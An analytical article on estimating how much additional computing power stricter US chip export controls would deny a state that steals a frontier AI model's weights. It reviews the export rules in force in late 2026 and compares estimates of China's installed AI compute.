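# How much more computing power could be denied to a state that steals a frontier AI model

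## What has to be estimated

Export controls on AI chips ban, or require case-by-case licenses for, foreign sales of the processors that train and run AI models. The United States has applied such controls broadly to China since October 2022. It and several allies also restrict the memory and manufacturing equipment that China would need to make comparable chips itself. In 2026, some analysts began to argue that these controls should also be used to respond to the theft of American AI technology.

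Suppose an American developer discovers that intruders have copied one of its frontier models, meaning one of the most capable in the world at the time, and the US government traces the theft to a foreign state. Officials then ask what tighter chip controls would add. If the state is China, which has already been under such controls for four years, they need to estimate the added effect of stricter rules rather than the total effect of all the controls. The added effect is the difference between the computing power ("compute") that China would have under the existing rules and what it would have under stricter ones, after doing what it could to get round them.

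### What the thief has and what it still needs

A state that steals a model takes a file containing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without training it again. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes it difficult but not impossible to copy out of a company's network. Two weeks before she testified, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. The thief saves months of research, the cost of a world-class team and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training. It also escapes the developer's supervision. Just Security pointed out that holders of the weights can use a model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes or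 study it to build a rival.

Stealing weights differs from distillation, in which a developer puts questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Toner cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges for distillation. Distillation can shorten parts of a rival's work but cannot yield the whole model. The distinction matters because most of what American officials said in 2026 about penalties for AI theft concerned distillation. Toner's examples of outright theft from AI firms are internal messages at OpenAI, chip secrets at Google and the Mercor data. She gives no case of stolen frontier weights.

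A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. To produce each fragment of text, the computer has to multiply and add using a large share of those billions of numbers, and ordinary processors are far too slow. AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors that do enormous numbers of these operations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that became the standard of comparison. It also gives a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single accelerator at full load.

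Besides fast arithmetic, a model needs enough fast memory next to the processor to hold its weights. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory and its newer B300 has 288, so a three-terabyte file would fill 22 H200s or 11 B300s just to store one copy. Running a model to produce output, called inference, takes many copies if many people or programs use it at once.

### Where accelerators come from

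An accelerator has three main parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed it data. Advanced packaging connects the two. In the leading process, CoWoS, the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces each part to its makers. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips but leave the manufacturing to these firms. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has to rely on a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend series because US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

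Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs for the four big American chip designers rose from 52 to 63 per cent between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. It also calculates that these companies took over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Phones and personal computers also use advanced logic, so a chip designer that needs more can outbid other buyers. HBM is harder to get because only three companies supply it, and all of them are effectively sold out.

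The United States accounts for 41 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each, according to industry figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. ASML of the Netherlands is the world's only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Controls are possible only because the industry is this concentrated. The concentration also lets the United States act at several points (finished chips, memory, tools and the servicing of tools), though at some of them it needs the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean government to act as well.

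### Units

Chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be useful. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e.

American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. If a chip can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 500 trillion 16-bit ones, its TPP is 8,000 either way. Speed usually falls in proportion as bit length rises, so chips mostly rank the same on both measures.

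Both measure chips' rated performance and leave out memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. Leaving these out can make a large difference. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute. A thief wants to run the stolen model, so a count in H100e will overstate the usefulness of any chips it has that are strong in arithmetic but weak in memory. H100e is still the best common unit available, but it is a rough one for this purpose.

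### Marginal denial

A state can get compute in five ways. It has the chips it already owns, the installed base. It can import more legally, smuggle them, make its own, or rent time on chips in another country's data centres, which is called remote access. Its compute at a time *t* after a new rule takes effect is

$$C(t) = B + L(t) + S(t) + D(t) + R(t)$$

where *B* is the installed base on the day the rule starts, *L*, *S* and *D* are the legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic output that have accumulated since that day, and *R* is the capacity the state is renting at time *t*. (The formula ignores chips that wear out, which matters little over a year or two.) No export control can reduce *B*. That already limits what a response to theft can do, since the thief will own those chips on the day it gets the file.

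Marginal denial is the difference between two forecasts of *C*:

$$M(t) = C_{\text{today's rules}}(t) - C_{\text{tighter rules}}(t)$$

The first term is the compute the state would have at time *t* if today's rules stayed the same, not the compute it has now. It includes whatever the state's own factories and smugglers would have added by then.

In practice an analyst gets at *M* from the other end. One first works out the gross loss *G*, the compute that a measure would remove if the state did nothing about it, and then the share *s* that the state would replace by other means:

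$$M(t) = G(t) \times (1 - s(t))$$

Nearly all the uncertainty is in *s*. It should be low where a few suppliers control a scarce part, and high where substitutes are easy to get. It also tends to rise over time as smugglers find new routes and factories expand, so an estimate of *M* is of little use without a date.

A hypothetical state owns 1,000,000 H100e and rents another 200,000. Under today's rules, it would import 400,000 legally, smuggle 200,000 and make 200,000 over the next twelve months, for a total of 2,000,000. A new rule ends all legal imports, so the gross loss is 400,000, a fifth of the total. But the state recovers 160,000 of that through extra smuggling, so *s*, the share of the loss recovered, is 0.4. Marginal denial after a year is 240,000 H100e, or 12 per cent of the total.

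### Compute, money and months

Analysts measure a control's effect on its target by the compute the target loses, any extra it pays for the chips it still gets, or any delay in reaching a given level of compute, often without saying which. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats chip controls as a way to widen the gap in compute. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* uses time instead, citing the US government's AI evaluators. In May 2026 they placed one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier, and in July they judged another comparable to an American model about six months old.

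The measures don't always change together. Suppose that in the invented state, smuggled chips that replace legal imports cost $15,000 more per H100e. We can then compare the case above with one in which the smugglers do much better.

| After the ban on legal imports | Smugglers replace 40% | Smugglers replace 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute lost after a year | 240,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Extra money paid | $2.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
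| Delay in reaching 2,000,000 H100e | about 5 months | under 3 weeks |
| Delay in running a stolen model that needs 300,000 H100e | none | none |

The delays in the third row assume that the state keeps adding chips at its new, slower pace. The loss of compute in the right column is a sixth of that in the left, but the bill is more than twice as large. An official could correctly cite the $5.4 billion as evidence that the ban was hurting the state, even though the state would have almost all the compute it had planned for.

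The last row is the difficult case for neutralising a theft, because the state already owns more than three times the computing power the stolen model needs. It can start using the model at once by taking chips away from other work. The ban still limits how much of that other work the state can do.

Delay in months is the hardest of these measures to estimate and probably the most informative after a theft, because a stolen model loses its value as the thief's own models catch up. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. If that is right, a five-month delay in using a stolen model would remove most of the advantage. The same delay in reaching some national total of compute might not affect the use of the stolen model at all.

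### Denial and punishment

A government that tightens controls after a theft may want to deny the thief the use of the model. In that case, the only compute that counts is what the thief would have used on the model during the months when it was still better than anything else the thief could get. The government may instead want to punish the thief, to deter that state and others from further thefts. A loss anywhere in the thief's economy serves that purpose, so the $5.4 billion in the table counts in the ban's favour.

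In 2026, US officials and lawmakers tended to talk about punishment. In July, after the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements) would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. A bill before Congress, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would publicly name those responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Most arguments for denying computing power come from outside government. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that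 advanced chips allow firms to copy American models at scale and then deploy the results, and criticises the White House for leaving chip controls out of its response.

Unlike denial, punishment works only if the thief believes it would have escaped the penalty by not stealing. If Washington was going to tighten the controls anyway, Beijing loses nothing extra by taking the weights. It is also unclear how much China's leaders would mind. Lohn observes that their policy has been to favour domestic chips even when this causes near-term shortages, and a government that turns foreign chips away may not much mind losing them. Chinese companies evidently do want them, since by his account they have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth.

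### Two common errors

The most common way to overstate marginal denial is to credit a new measure with what an old one already does. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American rules effectively closed that market. A proposal in December 2026 for "cutting China off from HBM" should not count those shipments, because China lost that supply two years earlier. *G* includes only the memory that still gets through. Another mistake is to count sales that are permitted but not made. Washington loosened its controls on some chips late in 2025, but Lohn noted in April 2026 that, according to the Commerce Secretary, China had not bought any of them. If China had continued to buy none, withdrawing the permission would have denied it nothing.

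The other error is to report the gross loss as the net loss, which in effect sets *s* to zero. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting chips through the cloud a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot import them, so a ban on shipments that leaves rental open will remove much less computing power than the blocked chips would have supplied. The American Action Forum adds smuggling, foreign suppliers who fill the gap left by American firms, and technical adaptation. It also recalls that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the other side's acquisition of technology without preventing it. Still, it would be wrong to assume that a determined state replaces everything, because the world's HBM is sold out and some losses have no ready substitute at any price.

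The errors compound. Suppose a new rule bans 400,000 H100e of imports to the invented state. An analyst who adds the 300,000 that existing rules were already keeping out, and assumes that smugglers replace nothing, will conclude that the new rule denies the state 700,000 H100e. The true figure is 240,000 if smugglers replace 40 per cent of the 400,000, and 40,000 if they replace 90 per cent.

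## Establishing which controls are already in force

Marginal denial is measured against current rules, so the estimate starts from those in force in December 2026, listed below. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export controls, issued two relevant rules in November alone.

BIS usually restricts a product by requiring exporters to get a licence, and rarely bans one outright. It publishes the policy it will use to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it is free to approve them. The US government can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the policy, without changing the list of controlled products. Most of the chip rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia,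 Iran and North Korea. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can forbid a company in Malaysia to send a Taiwanese-made processor to China.

| Rule | What it forbids without a licence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Sales to China of chips that exceed limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips | Fast chips with slower links (until the 2023 rule) |
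| Chip rule, October 2023 | Sales of fast chips whatever their links, to China or to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere | Weaker chips; renting time on chips abroad |
| December 2024 package | Sales of HBM and of more kinds of chipmaking equipment | Ordinary memory, many older tools, existing stockpiles |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Advanced processors from contract chipmakers, unless there is evidence that they are not AI chips | Processors from approved designers |
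| Licensing rule, January 2026 | Nothing new | H200-class and weaker chips, case by case |
| Subsidiary guidance, May 2026 | Nothing new; confirms the 2023 rule on Chinese companies abroad | Continued use of chips already in data centres |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies; most sales to five more countries | Smaller rentals; systems that recommend products or posts |
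| Affiliates Rule | Nothing before 10 January 2027 | Sales to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted companies |

### How the chip rules developed

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by slowing the links on two of its chips and selling the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion and set limits by TPP and by TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet those limits, with slow arithmetic but plenty of fast memory. Sellers have needed a licence for the H20 since April 2025, when BIS imposed the restrictions described in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Each time, the seller adapted within months. Estimates of a new performance limit's effect should therefore allow for the seller's response as well as the buyer's.

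In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) expanded the controls on chipmaking equipment and on goods made abroad with US technology. It also introduced the memory limits that ended Samsung's HBM sales to China. The foundry rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), followed a month later. It requires a contract chipmaker such as TSMC to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless the chipmaker has grounds to think otherwise, such as the designer's approved status. The November 2026 rule gave some foreign designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

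### Chinese companies outside China

BIS first required licences for chip sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies in November 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide, moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports that data centre operators may keep using and servicing the chips they have "until further notice", provided that they otherwise comply with the regulations.

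A proposal to ban chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad would therefore add no new legal restriction. The guidance may have stopped some sales by companies that had misread the rules. Withdrawing the permission for existing data centres could affect chips that have already been delivered, but only those outside China, where local governments might help to enforce the withdrawal.

The rules on renting chips were less clear. The October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not expressly state whether that included selling such an entity time on the chips. Companies built data centres in Southeast Asia to sell that time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the supply of chips to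 such data centres. (It uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.) A proposal in December to close the cloud loophole would therefore repeat what BIS had done, at least in law, a few weeks earlier.

### Model weights

The November rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this removed 4E091, the export classification for AI model weights. The United States now controls the chips a stolen model would run on but has no export classification for the model itself.

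This probably makes little difference to a theft. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and a state that breaks into a company's network would not have applied for a licence. The classification would have let prosecutors add an export-control charge to those for hacking and theft of trade secrets, but it would not have taken any compute away from the thief.

### The Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List can avoid some of the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in September 2025, would extend the restrictions to any company owned 50 per cent or more by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule for one year that November, after a trade agreement with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provided for the rule to take effect again automatically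 on 10 November 2026.

The Affiliates Rule remains suspended until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November. The law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. The trade truce between the United States and China expires the same day. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China's suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports.

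The rule would do little to further restrict access to finished AI chips, because selling those to any company headquartered in China already requires a licence, whether or not the company is listed. It would mainly affect goods that require a licence only when the buyer is listed, including some parts and equipment for chip factories. It could also disqualify some subsidiaries that might otherwise get H200s, since the January 2026 rule excludes buyers subject to the Entity List's restrictions. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245 across all products, although a single application can cover many goods.

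The truce's expiry date makes the baseline hard to set. If the truce lapses in January, the Affiliates Rule will return whether or not anyone has stolen a model, so its effect will count as part of the baseline. If the two governments would otherwise have extended the truce, letting the rule return would be a real penalty for theft, but Washington would have to weigh it against the rare earths that China might withhold in response.

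### Legal sales under the January 2026 rule

The most obvious way to tighten the chip controls is to stop licensing the advanced chips that American companies may still sell to China. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

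An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the first limit allows chips of up to about 1.3 H100e. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second, only just fits. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has about three-quarters more memory. The count in H100e therefore understates how much these chips would add to a thief's ability to run a stolen model.

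Several other conditions apply:

- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. The cap applies to each product separately, so a chip that sold poorly in America cannot go to China in bulk.
- **American supply.** The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or take factory capacity from chips meant for one.
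- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has to check a sample of every shipment, and has to do so on American soil.
- **Buyers.** Military users are excluded, including as remote customers. The exporter has to describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and has to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.

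The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country, pass its test and leave again. Financial Express reports that a 25 per cent import tariff applies to H200s that take this route. BIS still presumes it will refuse permission to send the same chip to China from a third country.

The exporter does not have to certify the origin of the models that will run on the chips. The rule restricts what cloud providers may do with weights trained on the licensed chips, but this does not cover a stolen model, which was trained elsewhere.

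Washington could end these sales quickly. BIS can already refuse every new application under case-by-case review. The January rule took effect the day it was published, without public comment, and a rule reversing it could do the same.

### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the records, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send. Báo Quảng Ninh, a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that the approvals covered 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. The approved chips are equivalent to between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100e, depending on how many were AMD's MI325Xs.

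Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and BYD's 4,000. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences.

Chips that have been approved for export have not necessarily been delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the committee's records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Reuters found in May that about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

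Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The week before, Nvidia had removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of selling to China, and on 16 November the government had announced the remote-access rule. Nvidia can easily afford to stop, since the $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

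Nvidia has not said how many chips the $2.4 billion bought. It would be about 70,000 at the H100's release price of $34,000, or 96,000 at $25,000, and fewer if the total includes servers or networking equipment. This range fits reasonably well with a Reuters report, cited by Financial Express, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

It does not fit with the same report's figure of around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $34,000 apiece, those chips would be worth $20 billion, more than eight times what Nvidia says it sold to Chinese customers in the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia recorded the sales under intermediaries in other countries, or had not yet counted them as revenue. The 600,000 figure may also be wrong. Nvidia refers to "limited volumes" in a statement quoted in Hindustan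 Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, and 600,000 would be about two-thirds of everything BIS had approved by May. An estimate that depends on these chips needs to be calculated both with and without them.

AMD's deliveries are even harder to determine. AMD responded to the committee's disclosure by saying that it complies with US export law, which does not show whether any MI325Xs have gone to China. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) described AMD as focusing there on AI-capable personal computers, small devices that run models locally, and partnerships with developers and universities. This is weak evidence that its sales of data-centre chips there are modest, and AMD has not announced a halt like Nvidia's.

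### What a ban on these sales would deny

Three parties can stop a legal import. Washington can refuse the licence, the seller can decline to ship, and Beijing can keep the chips out, as it has been doing with many H200s to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. The number that arrives is the smallest of the amounts that the three will allow:

$$L = \min(L_{\text{Washington}},\ L_{\text{seller}},\ L_{\text{Beijing}})$$

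A ban sets the first term to zero, so the gross loss equals the sales that the seller and Beijing would otherwise have allowed. With Nvidia out of the market, those are currently only AMD's. The table shows the gross loss over a year under different assumptions about what would happen without a ban, counting each chip as one H100e.

| Without a ban, over the next twelve months | Gross loss from a ban |
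|---|---|
| Nvidia stays out and AMD ships very little | Close to zero |
| Nvidia resumes at the pace of its last quarter | 280,000 to 380,000 H100e |
| Exporters deliver everything BIS had approved by May | 200,000 to 800,000 H100e |

The last range is wide because the 600,000 chips said to be in Hong Kong may not exist, or may not be among those approved. If they are, only about 200,000 of the approved chips have yet to leave the United States. Otherwise, nearly 800,000 are still there.

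The top row best describes December 2026, but Nvidia has not said that its halt is permanent, and its next chief executive may take a different view. Assuming a one-in-four chance that Nvidia resumes at the old pace, the expected gross loss is 70,000 to 95,000 H100e over the year. Marginal denial would be lower still, because smuggled and Chinese-made chips would replace part of that loss. The 3.4 million chips that exporters applied to send do not indicate the size of the loss, since applications cost little and companies have an incentive to request more than they expect to sell.

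Beijing's import restrictions are the least stable part of the baseline, because a theft could lead Beijing to relax them. If China's leaders had just acquired a frontier model and lacked the compute to use it widely, they might decide that building up their own chip industry could wait. The chips in Hong Kong would then be the quickest extra supply available. A ban on new exports would not affect them, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and the chips are already there. Washington could try to forbid their transfer to the mainland buyers, since its controls also cover transfers within a country, but it would have great difficulty enforcing this on Chinese territory.

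### The dispute over the licences

The day after the committee released its figures, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that there was no need for further limits on sales of Nvidia's older chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh. He said that the existing controls were appropriate and that the government had now dealt with remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that Bessent's own department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access.

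The administration's argument for the sales is commercial. Kessler argued in January that selling H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Huang had long said that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Beijing apparently sees some truth in this, since it is holding the chips back.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has led the opposition. In December 2025 he introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). At a hearing the next month, he said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. The expert witnesses doubted that China was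 about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips would help its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill of his that would require licences for certain chips.

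By April, Mast wanted to go further. He and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called for an end to Beijing's access to American and allied technology in that committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), issued after a classified briefing. Their concern is partly military. Mast linked AI chips to the fighting in Ukraine and Iran and to decisions about nuclear weapons in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. The licensing records drew further criticism. Outlook India quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who found it "astonishing" that companies the Pentagon associates with China's military accounted for over 30 per cent of the approved chips. He also questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the risks.

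Bessent is right that a ban would currently remove very little. But so few chips are reaching China largely because of choices by Nvidia and Beijing, and either could reverse course without consulting him. If that happened, several hundred thousand chips could enter China under the licences within a year. Withdrawing the licences while Nvidia is not selling would cost American companies almost nothing. That is a good argument for a ban as a precaution, but a much less convincing one for a ban as a punishment for theft, because China's leaders would be losing chips that they have mostly been refusing to let in.

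## Counting the compute China already has

The largest part of China's compute is the chips already installed there. Nobody publishes the total, so analysts estimate it from sales records, company reports and informed guesses. The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its total is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) as of roughly the end of 2025.

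| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia and AMD revenue |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulations |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports, Epoch AI's estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

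Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue and Epoch AI has converted it into chip counts. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the 2022 rule, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the 2023 rule. They later bought nearly 1.5 million H20s. AMD's sales to China were small.

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, sold 470,000 chips, but they are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. Eight smaller firms supplied the rest. The number of chips is fairly reliable, but the conversion into H100e relies on the makers' advertised speeds. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly worse than an H20 for training, although in this count it has about five times the H20's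 arithmetic speed.

For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown, such as the number of chips in a shipment, from a plausible range. He repeated this 200,000 times to get a spread of totals. The median was 240,000 H100e. It rose to 312,000 when he added one case that was reported later, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

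Zakaria also simulated rented capacity, starting from known data centres. The biggest uncertainty among these is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that belongs to Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. He then scaled up the result to allow for data centres that nobody has reported. He considers this the weakest part of the count, and he is probably right. He asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. Another estimate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range as wide as 670,000 to 9 million H100e, though it rates the low end as more likely.

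Smuggling is the bigger source of uncertainty about the installed base, because smuggled chips are already in China and the range for their number spans a factor of seven. The range for the whole count is also crude, since it runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90 per cent range narrows to about 2.2 to 4 million.

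### Working back from demand

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimates the country's compute from the work its AI systems do. He estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips in service are idle part of the time, so he divides by 55 per cent, which gives 431,000. For training, he takes the chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises them by half to allow for under-reporting, and scales the result up to cover the country's other developers. That adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. He then assumes that only 20 per cent of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million.

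Corvino and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished, but their agreement is still only weak confirmation. The final step divides by a share of 20 per cent, which multiplies the earlier result, and any error in it, by five. Corvino also thinks any share from 10 to 30 per cent is plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

That step may also count idle time twice. If 20 per cent is the share of chips in use, the calculation should divide the number of chips in use by 20 per cent. On Corvino's figures, that number is about 271,000 H100e (237,000 for inference and a year-round average of 34,000 for training), and the total falls to 1.4 million. The two articles also measure slightly different things. Corvino's total is a stock of chips that China has bought, many of them in transit or awaiting installation. Zakaria's includes a million H100e of mostly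 rented capacity, and customers paying by the hour have little reason to leave it idle.

Corvino's forecasts show the limits of estimating compute from demand. If AI use in China grew fivefold in 2026, by his formula the country would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year, more than half of the world's total at the start. Companies that could not get the chips would presumably use their existing ones more intensively or ration their users. Demand still gives a useful lower bound, since China could hardly do its current AI work with much less than half a million H100e.

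### Other counts

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of roughly 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's figure is far higher, largely because it includes smuggled chips, rented capacity and Chinese designers other than Huawei. Without these, ChinaTalk's count is about 1.16 million. This close match is not independent confirmation, since Zakaria took most of those numbers from Epoch AI. The two sources differ more on smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e. Using that estimate instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to 2 million.

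China is far behind on either figure. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and that Google alone has about 5 million H100e, nearly three times the total inside China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e in November 2026. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100e.

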